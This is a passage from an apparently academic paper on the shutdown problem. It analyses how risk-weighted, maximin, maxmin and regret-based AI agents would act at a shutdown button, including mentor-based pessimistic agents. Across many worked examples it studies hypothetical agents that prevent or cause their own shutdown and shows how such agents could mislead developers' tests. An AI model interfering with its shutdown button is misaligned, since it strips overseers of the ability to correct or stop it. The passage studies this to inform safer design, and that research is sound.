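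He compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they should not pay their taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they would rather have kept the money. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a driver refuses to pay $10 to protect a parked car from vandals. Thornley replies that the driver makes a mistake because they would rather pay and have an intact windshield than save the money and have a smashed one. The neutral agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own preferences.

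That reply defends the agent's consistency, but Thorstad's complaint is about how useful the agent is to its users. They may well want it to keep working longer when more time would do more good. A neutral agent won't give up even a little to get that extra time, and the same indifference to extra time keeps it from giving anything up to avoid shutdown.

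## Risk-weighted and rank-dependent agents

A cautious agent that follows a rank-dependent rule can prefer staying on to shutting down and still press its own shutdown button. Rank-dependent rules weight an outcome partly by its rank and generally violate betweenness. Neither weakened First Theorem covers these rules unless U or P dominates the other, so we have to work out what the agent does from the rule itself.

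### How the rule works

The economist John Quiggin published a rule of this kind in 1982 under the name anticipated utility. In Menahem Yaari's dual theory, from 1987, the agent values every dollar equally, so its attitude to risk depends only on how it treats probabilities. The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed risk-weighted expected utility in 2013. As Easwaran (2026) notes in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, Buchak's formula is identical to Quiggin's, but she means it as an account of rational choice, whereas he meant to describe how people choose.

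Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, explains the rule with a choice between two jobs. A dull but stable job is worth 4. A start-up is worth 1 if it fails (probability 0.2), 4 if it does moderately well (0.5), 6 if it does very well (0.29) and 7 if it is an amazing success (0.01). The usual sum of utilities times probabilities gives the start-up an expected utility of 4.01. We get the same number by adding up gains. The person is sure of at least 1, has an 80 percent chance of 3 more, a 30 percent chance of another 2 and a 1 percent chance of another 1:

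1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01.

A risk-weighted agent applies its risk function r to the probabilities in this second sum. Let u₁, u₂, …, uₙ be the possible utilities from worst to best, and let qᵢ be the probability of getting at least uᵢ. The value of the lottery is then

V = u₁ + r(q₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(q₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + … + r(qₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(x) = x², the start-up is worth 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.10, and the agent takes the stable job. If r(x) is the square root of x, the start-up is worth 4.88 and the agent joins it.

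The square is convex, meaning its graph gets steeper from left to right. It therefore reduces the weight of less likely gains by a larger proportion, which makes the agent cautious. The square root is concave, so its graph flattens and the agent seeks risk. A straight line, r(x) = x, gives expected utility. Some of the finance literature uses the opposite convention. *Risk sharing, measuring variability, and distortion riskmetrics* (2023) calls a Yaari agent risk averse when its distortion function, the counterpart of r, is concave.

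Developers may have reasons to build cautious agents of this kind. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán 2024) points out that an AI system that acts for someone needs some attitude to risk. It could copy its user's attitude, or its developers could fix or limit it. Most people are at least somewhat risk averse in most situations, so a faithful copy would usually be cautious. One example in the paper compares a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1 with a coin flip that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected utility of 4.5, but with r(x) = x² the first has a risk-weighted expected utility of 1.75 and the second about −500,000.

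### Which conditions the rule meets

The formula gives every lottery a number that depends only on the lottery itself, so the agent satisfies Completeness, Transitivity and Option Set Independence. It therefore also satisfies Chernoff's condition, which means that if the agent picks A when B and C are also available, it would still pick A if B were the only alternative. The University of Washington's *ProblemSet4 Risk Weighted Expected Utility* includes an exercise on whether the formula satisfies this condition.

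The agent meets the swap condition and can satisfy Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation and Backward Induction. However, its view of a plan may change as events unfold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the most widely discussed worry about such theories.

If r is strictly increasing, the agent also strictly respects stochastic dominance. Easwaran explains this by rewriting the formula so that each utility's weight is the difference between two neighboring values of r. A strictly increasing r makes all the weights positive, so improving any possible outcome raises the value of the lottery.

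That leaves Better Chances, which for this agent is equivalent to betweenness. The only risk-weighted agents that satisfy betweenness are expected utility maximizers. The proof assumes that r is continuous and that utilities can take any value in some range.

We can choose U and P over three outcomes (low, middle and top) so that moving from U to P raises the chance of getting at least the middle outcome across one range of probabilities, and lowers the chance of getting the top outcome across a lower range that does not overlap with the first. We can then set the utilities so that the agent's total gain on the higher range equals its total loss on the lower one, which makes U and P equally good. Betweenness requires a half-and-half mixture of U and P to be exactly as good as either, so halfway from U to P the agent must have made the same share of its total gain as of its total loss.

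Let m be the share of r's rise over a stretch that occurs by the midpoint. We move up the high stretch, so the share of the gain at the midpoint is m(high). We move down the low stretch, so the share of the loss at the midpoint is 1 − m(low). Betweenness therefore requires m(high) = 1 − m(low). The function r(x) = x² fails this test. Between 0.6 and 0.8, about 46 percent of its rise occurs by the midpoint. Between 0.2 and 0.4, about 42 percent does, so 1 − m(low) is about 58 percent.

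For any three separate stretches A, B and C, in order from lowest to highest, comparing them in pairs gives m(B) = 1 − m(A), m(C) = 1 − m(A) and m(C) = 1 − m(B). The first two equations imply that m(B) = m(C), and the third then makes both of them one half. Since B could be any stretch strictly between 0 and 1, r completes half its rise over every such stretch by the stretch's midpoint. A continuous function with this property is a straight line, so r(x) = x and the agent maximizes expected utility.

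### Why a cautious agent never chooses Leave

Thornley does not discuss rank-dependent rules, but we can put his shutdown-influencing state into Buchak's formula. Suppose a risk-weighted agent has a strictly convex risk function and satisfies Backward Induction and Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. The agent then strictly prefers at least one of Prevent and Cause over Leave, unless U and P give the same probability of reaching each level of value.

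For the proof, list all the utilities that U or P could bring, from v₁ at the bottom to vₙ at the top. Let Uᵢ be the chance that staying on brings at least vᵢ, and Pᵢ the chance that shutting down does. As in the proof about dominance, an action with press probability p reaches vᵢ with probability Uᵢ − p(Uᵢ − Pᵢ). Its value is therefore

V(p) = v₁ + the sum, for i from 2 to n, of r(Uᵢ − p(Uᵢ − Pᵢ)) × (vᵢ − vᵢ₋₁).

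1. The expression inside r is a straight line in p. If Uᵢ and Pᵢ differ, the line has a slope, and a strictly convex function of a sloping line is strictly convex in p. If they are equal, the term is constant.
2. Each term is multiplied by a positive gap between two utilities, so V(p) is strictly convex as long as Uᵢ and Pᵢ differ at some level.
3. The press probability g under Leave lies strictly between f and h. Strict convexity puts V(g) below the straight line that joins V(f) and V(h), so V(g) is lower than the larger of the two.

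If U and P do give the same probabilities at every level, V is constant and the agent is indifferent among the three actions.

The result holds for any number of outcomes, any degree of caution and any press probabilities. Leave can tie for best under a betweenness rule, but for a cautious risk-weighted agent it can tie only if U and P have the same probability distribution over values. If such an agent could choose any press probability from f to h, it would choose either f or h.

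Economists call a rule quasi-convex in mixtures if it never ranks a mixture above both of its parts. This property is enough to prevent a strict preference for Leave. In *Quasi-convexity in mixtures for generalized rank-dependent functions*, Wang and Wu (2022) characterize it for a wide class of rules that includes rank-dependent utility, though they write about decision analysis and risk management, not AI.

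### Preferring to stay on and pressing the button

The theorem does not determine which way the agent interferes. In the running example, with r(x) = x², staying on is worth 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 and shutting down is worth 1, so the agent prefers to stay on. Easwaran's version of the formula clearly shows how the agent evaluates the three actions. Under Prevent, the chance of getting at least 5 is 0.3, so success has a weight of 0.3² = 0.09. The chance of getting at least 1 is 0.7, so shutdown has a weight of 0.7² − 0.3² = 0.40. Failure has the remaining 0.51.

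| Option | Weight on failure (0) | Weight on shutdown (1) | Weight on success (5) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on for certain | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Prevent | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| Leave | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Cause | 0.0975 | 0.90 | 0.0025 | 0.9125 |
| Shutdown for certain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The agent chooses Cause, which raises the chance that humans press the button from 0.6 to 0.9, even though it prefers staying on to shutting down. We would expect it to choose Prevent based on the First Theorem, or on the value of staying on alone. The weighted-utility agent with weights 3, 2 and 1 also values staying on at 1.25 and shutdown at 1, but it chooses Prevent because its rule satisfies betweenness.

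The table also shows that this happens because the weight on shutdown equals its probability in this example, while the weight on success falls with the square of its probability. At a press probability of 0.6, success is already unlikely, so the agent gives it very little weight. Moving from Leave to Cause reduces the weight on success by 0.0375, which lowers the total value by 0.1875, and increases the weight on shutdown by 0.3, which raises the total value by 0.3.

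The agent values a draw between the risky project, worth 1.25, and shutdown, worth 1, at only 0.80, which is less than either is worth alone. Shutdown is worth 1 to this agent because the result is guaranteed, and the draw removes that guarantee. The draw also makes success less likely than it would be if the agent were sure to stay on. A defender of Buchak's theory can therefore say that the agent has consistent reasons for disliking the draw, although those reasons still lead it to interfere with the button.

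The agent's preferred manipulation depends on the press probabilities. In this example V(p) = 1.25 − 1.5p + 1.25p², which is lowest at p = 0.6, so the agent chooses the action that puts p further from 0.6. If Prevent could lower the press probability to 0.2 instead of 0.4, its value would be 1.00 and the agent would choose it.

The reversal can also go the other way, so that the agent resists shutdown even though it would prefer certain shutdown to staying on. Suppose shutdown is worth 1.3 and the press probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Prevent is then worth 1.14, Leave 1.00 and Cause 0.96.

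This makes the agent hard to test. Developers might offer it a straight choice between continuing and shutting down, see that it prefers to continue, and guard against attempts to block the button, which would be the wrong thing to guard against in the running example.

### No reward for shutdown removes the incentive

Soares and colleagues could make an expected utility maximizer indifferent by setting the reward for shutdown at exactly the right level. For a cautious risk-weighted agent in the running example, no such level exists. If shutdown is worth s, with s between 0 and 5, the three actions have these values:

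- Prevent: 0.45 + 0.4s
- Leave: 0.2 + 0.6s
- Cause: 0.0125 + 0.9s

The agent chooses Prevent when s is below 0.875 and Cause when s is above it. At s = 0.875, Prevent and Cause are both worth 0.80 and Leave is worth only 0.725, so the agent switches straight from one manipulation to the other. It prefers staying on until s reaches 1.25, so between 0.875 and 1.25 it chooses Cause even though it prefers to stay on.

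Changing how cautious the agent is produces the same kind of jump. With shutdown kept at 1 and r(x) = xᵏ, a larger k makes the agent more cautious. The agent switches from Prevent to Cause when k is about 1.89, but it does not start to prefer shutdown until k is about 2.32.

Even an agent that is exactly indifferent between staying on and shutting down will interfere with the button. If success is worth 4 instead of 5 and r(x) = x², both options are worth 1, and V(p) = 1 − p + p². If the press probabilities are 0.1 for Prevent, 0.5 for Leave and 0.9 for Cause, then Prevent and Cause are each worth 0.91, while Leave is worth 0.75. The agent is indifferent between a certain press and no press, but it strongly prefers either to not knowing which will happen. Aiming for such an agent is therefore not safe, even though the First Theorem does not cover this case.

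When staying on has no downside, the agent again prefers actions that make a button press less likely. Suppose the project yields 5 if it succeeds and 2 if it fails. Staying on then dominates shutdown, and an action with press probability p is worth 1 + 1.75(1 − p)², which falls as p rises.

| Staying on brings | Press probabilities | Prevent | Leave | Cause | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.9125 | Cause |
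| 4 or 0 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.91 | Prevent or Cause |
| 5 or 2 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 | 1.63 | 1.28 | 1.0175 | Prevent |

A cautious risk-weighted agent is a fairly good counterexample to Thornley's suspicion that no sensible agent could violate Better Chances. It still prefers a higher chance of a good result to a lower one, and it violates the condition only when it compares mixtures of gambles. A developer could plausibly want such an agent. But this kind of violation does not help with the shutdown button, because it gives the agent a reason to interfere with the button even where an expected utility maximizer would be indifferent.

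### Risk-seeking agents

If r is strictly concave instead of strictly convex, V(p) is strictly concave by the same proof. A mixture can then be worth more than either of its parts, so the agent may strictly prefer Leave. This is the first agent discussed here that may do so without caring about the manipulation itself or violating the swap condition.

Let r(x) be the square root of x, and suppose success is worth √2 (about 1.414), with shutdown still at 1 and failure at 0. Staying on is then worth √0.5 × √2 = 1, the same as shutdown. For the mixtures, V(p) = √((1 + p)/2) + 0.414 × √((1 − p)/2). This rises from 1 at p = 0 to a peak of about 1.08 at p = 0.71, then falls back to 1 at p = 1. The agent overweights small chances, so it favors a lottery that makes shutdown likely but leaves a small chance of success.

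What the agent does therefore depends on how likely the humans already are to press the button:

| Press probabilities (Prevent, Leave, Cause) | Prevent | Leave | Cause | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 1.019 | 1.051 | 1.073 | Cause |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 | 1.064 | 1.080 | 1.067 | Leave |
| 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 | 1.082 | 1.067 | 1.027 | Prevent |

With the press probabilities of the running example, the agent leaves the button alone, but only because the humans' probability of pressing it happens to be close to the one the agent most prefers. If something alarms the humans and they become 90 percent likely to press the button, the agent tries to stop them, even though they may then have good reason to shut it down.

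The window is also narrow in the value of success. If success is worth 1 + c, V peaks at p = (1 − c²)/(1 + c²), which reaches zero when success is worth 2. If success is worth more than 2, V falls from p = 0 to p = 1 and the agent chooses Prevent. With press probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, Leave is best only if success is worth between about 1.36 and 1.57. In the original running example, where success is worth 5, Prevent is worth 3.03, Leave 2.68 and Cause 1.87.

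This is still a range of values, whereas the balance Soares and colleagues found was a single point. An engineer who had precise knowledge of the project's value and the humans' intentions could aim for that range. But an agent of this kind treats a 10 percent chance of a prize as if it were a 32 percent chance, so it would also gamble on unlikely successes in the rest of its work. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that AI systems with reckless attitudes to risk can expose their developers to legal, reputational and moral liability.

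### S-shaped weighting

Many people both buy lottery tickets and insure their homes. A risk function that is convex or concave throughout does not easily explain this, so psychologists and economists often use one shaped like a reversed S, concave at low probabilities and convex at high ones. Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, applies weights of this kind to gains and losses separately.

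A simple function with this shape is r(x) = 3x − 6x² + 4x³. It turns a 10 percent chance into a weight of 24.4 percent and a 90 percent chance into 75.6 percent, and it leaves a 50 percent chance unchanged. The agent therefore gives extra weight to both an unlikely best outcome and an unlikely worst one.

In the running example, V(p) = 2.5 − 1.5p³. This falls as p rises, so the agent chooses Prevent. The bend in the curve is easier to see when the project is unlikely to succeed. If the project has a 10 percent chance of success, worth 4, and is otherwise worth 0, staying on is worth 0.976 to this agent, slightly less than shutdown.

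| Press probabilities (Prevent, Leave, Cause) | Prevent | Leave | Cause | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 1.054 | 1.068 | 1.037 | Leave |
| 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.803 | 0.804 | 0.864 | Cause |

At low press probabilities, the relevant chances all lie on the concave part of the curve, so the agent behaves like a risk seeker. At high press probabilities, the chance of getting at least the value of shutdown lies on the convex part, so the agent wants to be surer of a press. The opposite curve, which neglects small chances and is convex before it is concave, can favor Leave when the relevant chances are high.

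If an agent's risk function is strictly concave on some interval, however short, the agent strictly prefers Leave in some cases. We can choose U and P so that, as p goes from 0 to 1, the chance of at least the middle outcome rises and the chance of the top outcome falls, with both staying inside the interval. V is then strictly concave, and we can put its peak exactly at g by adjusting how much better the top outcome is than the middle one. The agent then does best by leaving the button alone. However, someone would have to arrange the agent's prospects to produce such a case.

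Researchers have begun to fit prospect-theory models, which include a probability weighting function, to the choices of language models. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) describes one method, in which a model chooses between a gamble, such as a 30 percent chance of $200 and otherwise $100, and several certain amounts from $100 to $200. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that prospect-theory models fitted best for 8 of 9 language models, although the choices largely tracked expected value. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) found better fits for larger models but no reliable fit for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. A good fit does not establish that a model's weighting function is convex, because the theory explains choices with several parameters. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), for example, estimates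 four, only one of which sets the curvature of the weighting function. Even an exact curve for dollar gambles would not predict what a model would do at its shutdown button, because that also depends on how much it values shutdown and its project, and on whether it weighs the chance of the button being pressed as it weighs the chance of winning money.

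## Worst-case agents

An agent that judges each option by its worst possible outcome seldom has a reason to interfere with its shutdown button, or to do anything else. Milder versions of the rule make the agent useful, but most of them also give it reasons to interfere with the button.

The two worst-case rules have similar names but treat known probabilities differently. Maximin ranks options by their worst outcome, while maxmin expected utility ranks them by their lowest expected utility across the probabilities the agent considers possible. If a coin is known to be fair, a maximin agent values a bet on heads as if it will lose. A maxmin expected utility agent values that bet as an expected utility maximizer would, and is pessimistic only if it doesn't know whether the coin is fair.

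### Maximin and the conditions of the First Theorem

A mixture of two lotteries can produce any trajectory that either lottery can produce. A maximin agent therefore values the mixture the same as the worse of the two, whatever probability each has, and this is enough to check the conditions.

Like a risk-weighted agent, a maximin agent satisfies Completeness, Transitivity and Option Set Independence, and it can satisfy Backward Induction and Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. It even meets the broad reading of the indifference-shift condition, because replacing part of a larger lottery with a lottery that has the same worst case doesn't change the larger lottery's worst case.

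The only theorem condition that a worst-case agent violates is Better Chances. It considers a 90 percent chance of a cure no better than a 10 percent chance, because both can fail. It also violates the Continuity axiom of expected utility theory. A mixture of outcomes worth 5 and 0 is worth 0 to the agent if the worse outcome is possible, and 5 otherwise, so no mixture is exactly as good as an outcome worth 1.

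### When a maximin agent interferes

Thornley does not discuss maximin, but we can apply the rule to his shutdown-influencing state. The press probability under Leave is neither 0 nor 1, so Leave could lead to either U or P and is worth the lower of their worst cases. Prevent and Cause are worth the same as Leave unless they settle whether the button is pressed. If Prevent rules out a press, it is worth the worst case of U, and if Cause makes a press certain, it is worth the worst case of P. The agent therefore strictly prefers to interfere only when interfering guarantees the lottery with the better worst case.

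| Staying on brings | Press probabilities | Prevent | Leave | Cause | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Any |
| 5 or 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Cause |
| 5 or 2 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Any |
| 5 or 2 | 0, 0.6, 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Prevent |

In the running example, the agent has no incentive either to manipulate the button or to leave it alone, and the rule allows it to pick Prevent or Cause.

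Thornley allows Prevent to rule out a press and Cause to guarantee one. He later argues that a capable agent never gives any run length a probability of zero, which suggests that such cases are rare. If so, a capable maximin agent would almost never strictly prefer to interfere.

That indifference would be hard to produce by training, because an agent that is only approximately maximin is not indifferent. Maximin is the limit of the risk function r(x) = xᵏ as k grows. With k = 10, Prevent is worth about 0.03 in the running example, Leave 0.11 and Cause 0.60. The values shrink as k rises further, but Cause has the highest value at every finite k above 1.89.

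### The cost of never ruling out disaster

Suppose the agent thinks that any action, including doing nothing, carries at least a one-in-a-billion chance of a disaster worth −20, and that nothing worse can happen. Every action is then worth −20, so the agent is indifferent between careful research and idling. More evidence could make the disaster less likely but would rarely rule it out. Refusing to treat anything as certain therefore makes the agent useless, though it also keeps the agent indifferent at the button.

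*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a 1994 learning method that maximized the worst-case return. It also reports that Gaskett found in 2003 that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

One fix is to break ties by expected utility, so that the agent prefers research to idling if both have the same worst case. In the running example, all three actions have a worst case of 0, so the agent picks Prevent, which has the highest expected utility. It does this even though it would choose certain shutdown, with a worst case of 1, over certainly staying on. Whenever no action makes an outcome certain, the worst cases tie, so this agent behaves at the button exactly like an expected utility maximizer.

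The agent could also break ties by choosing the action with the lowest probability of the worst outcome. The probability of the worst outcome, 0, is 0.3 under Prevent, 0.2 under Leave and 0.05 under Cause, so this agent chooses Cause. Designers could instead tell the agent to choose Leave in a tie and to use expected utility only for the ties that remain. The protection would then come from the priority on not interfering, and the worst-case rule would add nothing.

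Instead of adding a tie-breaker, designers could let the agent ignore the worst outcomes as long as their total probability is at most, say, 10 percent, and judge each action by the worst outcome that remains. The agent can then work despite a remote chance of disaster. But in the running example, Cause is now worth 1, because the 5 percent chance of 0 no longer counts, while Prevent and Leave are still worth 0. An action no longer has to make shutdown certain for the agent to prefer it.

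### Maxmin expected utility

The standard version of maxmin expected utility comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). It keeps Completeness, Transitivity and Continuity, but replaces Independence with weaker conditions. One of these, certainty-independence, requires that mixing two options with the same constant option never changes the preference between them. An option is constant if its result does not depend on the facts the agent is unsure about.

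In Thornley's framework, each action gives a single lottery, so an agent with a whole set of probability distributions does not fit it as he words it. We can still work out what such an agent does if it knows the press probabilities and the value of shutdown and is unsure only about its project. Let s be the value of shutdown and p the press probability. Under any one distribution, an action is worth ps + (1 − p) × the expected utility of staying on. The first part is the same under every distribution, so the lowest value of the whole is

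V(p) = ps + (1 − p)m,

where m is the lowest expected utility of staying on. This is a straight line in p. The agent chooses Prevent if m is greater than s and Cause if it is less, just as the First Theorem would predict. Certainty-independence gives the same result, because shutdown with a known value is a constant option.

If the agent knows only a range for the chance of success, the running example gives these values:

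| Chance of success | Staying on | Prevent | Leave | Cause | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.95 | Cause |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 | Prevent |

An expected utility maximizer that took the middle of either range would choose Prevent both times. The pessimistic agent considers only the bottom of the range, and it is indifferent among the three actions only if the lowest chance of success is exactly 0.2. Its behavior can therefore reverse as it learns. An agent that knows little about its project may try to get itself shut down. If experience then narrows the range to between 0.4 and 0.6, it will resist shutdown, even though the middle of the range has not moved. Developers who tested only the inexperienced agent would expect it to seek shutdown rather than resist it.

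How bad it is for an agent to cause its own shutdown depends on the circumstances. Thorstad's reason for tolerating it applies to a pessimistic agent that suspects its work could be catastrophic. That reason is much weaker for the agent in the table, which would cause its own shutdown because an ordinary project might achieve nothing.

### When interfering might backfire

Pessimism is more helpful if the agent is unsure what its interference would do. Suppose the agent knows that the project has an even chance of success, which makes staying on worth 2.5. It also knows that the press probability under Leave is 0.6. It has never tried to block the button, so it is unsure about Prevent, which might lower the press probability to 0.1 but might raise it to 0.8 if the humans noticed the attempt. The agent judges Prevent by the worse case, 2.5 − 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.3. Leave is worth 1.6 and Cause 1.15,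 so the agent strictly prefers to leave the button alone. An expected utility maximizer that put the press probability under Prevent at the midpoint, 0.45, would value Prevent at about 1.83 and choose it.

This is not strictly a shutdown-influencing state, because the agent isn't sure that Prevent makes a press less likely. But real attempts at interference often carry such a risk, and an agent would usually know less about the effects of an untried method than about those of doing nothing. Once the agent is sure that Prevent keeps the probability of a press below 0.6, this protection ends and it chooses Prevent.

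### Shutdown as a hedge

The agent may also be unsure what shutdown is worth. Suppose it considers two hypotheses and has no idea how likely either is. If its project is sound, staying on is worth 4 and shutdown is worth 1. If the project is flawed, staying on is worth 0 and shutdown is worth 3, because the humans will repair the project and finish it themselves. An action with press probability p is worth 4 − 3p under the first hypothesis and 3p under the second, and the agent judges the action by the lower value.

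| Press probabilities (Prevent, Leave, Cause) | Prevent | Leave | Cause | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 | Cause |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | Leave |
| 0.6, 0.8, 0.95 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.15 | Prevent |

With the usual press probabilities, the agent strictly prefers Leave. It values certain shutdown at 1, staying on for certain at 0, and the uncertain button at 1.8, because a mixture protects it against both hypotheses. Gilboa and Schmeidler formalize this preference for hedging in their other new condition, uncertainty aversion, which requires a mixture of two equally good options to be at least as good as either.

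V(p) is the lower of two straight lines, so its graph can have a peak but no dip. A cautious risk-weighted agent has the opposite curve. It dislikes not knowing whether the humans will press the button, whereas the hedging agent welcomes a known chance of a press because it protects it against something it knows less about. Like the risk-seeking agent, the hedging agent wants a particular press probability, here two thirds, and will interfere to get closer to it. The agent hedges only if the worst hypothesis for staying on differs from the worst one for shutdown. If one hypothesis is worst for both, V is a straight line again.

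An agent may have no prediction about what follows its own shutdown. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines a related gap in AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history. Researchers sometimes interpret the missing probability as a chance of death, but Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to interpret it as total ignorance about what comes next.

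For a worst-case agent, the two readings can lead to opposite choices at the button. The agent that puts its chance of success between 0.1 and 0.9 chooses Cause if shutdown has a known value of 1. If it instead thinks that what follows shutdown could be worth anything from 0 to 5, whatever happens to the project, it counts shutdown as 0. Prevent is then worth 0.3, Leave 0.2 and Cause 0.05, so the agent chooses Prevent. Designers of a worst-case agent would therefore have to specify what it should expect after the button is pressed.

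### Pessimistic agents with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter have the most developed proposal for a worst-case agent. Their agent is an idealized reinforcement learner that keeps a set of world-models and updates their probabilities from its observations. It selects models from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a fixed threshold β, such as 95 percent. It then chooses the policy that maximizes the lowest expected reward across those models. This is a form of maxmin expected utility in which the set of distributions shrinks or grows with the evidence. Leaving out the least likely models helps the agent avoid some of the paralysis of maximin.

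The agent also has a mentor, either a human or a policy that designers already know to be safe. The agent is more likely to hand over a decision when the mentor seems able to earn much more reward. It always does so when every available policy has a worst-case reward of zero, so that pessimism gives it no reason to choose one action over another.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's models include the true environment and the mentor's policy, and that the true rewards always stay above some positive number. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the chance that it asks for help falls to zero. In one example where the agent does better, the reward is 1 for choosing heads and 1/2 for choosing tails. The mentor flips a fair coin, but the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

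The main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before, unless the mentor causes it first. For any such event, some model matches the true world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence from before the event can distinguish this model from the truth. If β is high enough, the model stays in the agent's set of models, so causing the event has a worst-case value of zero.

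The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. The chance of failure is at most (1 − β) ÷ (c × w), where w is the initial weight of the true model and c is the weight of the gloomy copy relative to it. If c and w are both 0.01, β must be at least 0.999999 to keep that bound at or below 1 percent. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which would raise the true model's weight before the agent takes over.

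The result implies that an agent that has never seen anyone tamper with the shutdown button would probably not be the first to do so, even if nobody had defined tampering for it. This partly answers Thornley's doubt that training can produce a sufficiently general aversion to manipulation. But he also thinks that no simple formula defines manipulation, and a complicated definition could make c very small, which would require even more pessimism.

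The first press of the button is also unprecedented, so the agent's set of models may include one in which a press means zero reward forever. The agent would then have a reason to avoid a press by familiar means, such as asking its operators to wait. The operators could give the agent evidence against this model by pressing the button during the mentor's period of control, then restarting the agent and rewarding it as usual.

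### Pessimism without a worst-case rule

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a similarly cautious agent that maximizes ordinary expected utility at almost all times. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a large loss, −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from an untried plan and much to lose. If its expected value falls to −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action. With L = 1,000, a 0.2 percent chance of losing that amount at every future step is enough, since 0.998 × 1 − 0.002 × 1,000 = −1.002. The agent also hands control to a mentor at random times, less and less often, to learn from the mentor's actions.

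They prove a stronger safety result than Cohen and Hutter's. If L is large enough, the agent's own policy never causes a given event before a mentor does. The required L doubles with every extra bit in the length of the shortest program that can recognize the event.

The same reasoning can protect a shutdown button without any change to expected utility theory. In the running example, if choosing Prevent carried a 0.1 percent chance of an outcome worth −1,000, its expected utility would fall from 1.9 to about 0.9, below the 1.6 from Leave. The agent would leave the button alone because it believes interfering might have terrible consequences. It is therefore not in a shutdown-influencing state, because in such a state interfering changes only the chance that the button is pressed.

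Ebtekar and Cohen list several limits. Nobody can compute the agent exactly, though they think neural networks might approximate it. The agent treats good and bad novelty alike, so the design would also prevent it from achieving anything that requires abilities its mentors lack. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who took over from the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

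Other researchers have tried to obtain practical guarantees with a mentor's help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) identifies only two earlier papers that give reward guarantees for agents that ask for help when mistakes can be permanent. One allows an imperfect mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. However, its method requires calculations that are infeasible without strong assumptions.

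## Regret-based agents

The First Theorem does not cover the two best-known rules for regret-based agents, because minimax regret violates Option Set Independence and regret theory violates Transitivity. In a shutdown-influencing state, agents that follow these rules still mostly behave as the theorem predicts. An agent that follows one version of minimax regret leaves the button alone in a fairly wide range of cases, but only if it has few other ways to influence whether the button is pressed.

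### The button as a random draw

Regret depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and the lotteries in Thornley's framework do not contain that information. Decision theorists represent this information using states of nature. A state of nature settles every fact the agent is unsure about, so each action has one definite result in that state. Thornley points out that his own framework uses "state" differently, to mean the condition of the environment at a given time.

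To apply a regret rule, we therefore have to add an assumption about the button. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 is drawn at random, and the humans press the button if it is below the press probability of the agent's action. In the running example, a draw of 0.5 leads to a press under Leave (0.6) and Cause (0.9), but not under Prevent (0.4). A low number can represent a day when the humans are determined to press. If they press despite Prevent, they would also have pressed under Leave. Whether the project would succeed doesn't depend on the draw or on the agent's action.

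| Draw | Project | Prevent | Leave | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Either | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Would succeed | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Would fail | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | Would succeed | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | Would fail | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 0.9 | Would succeed | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Above 0.9 | Would fail | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Minimax regret

Leonard Savage proposed the minimax regret rule in 1951. An action's regret in a given state is the value of the best action available in that state minus the action's own value. The agent chooses the action whose largest regret across all states is smallest.

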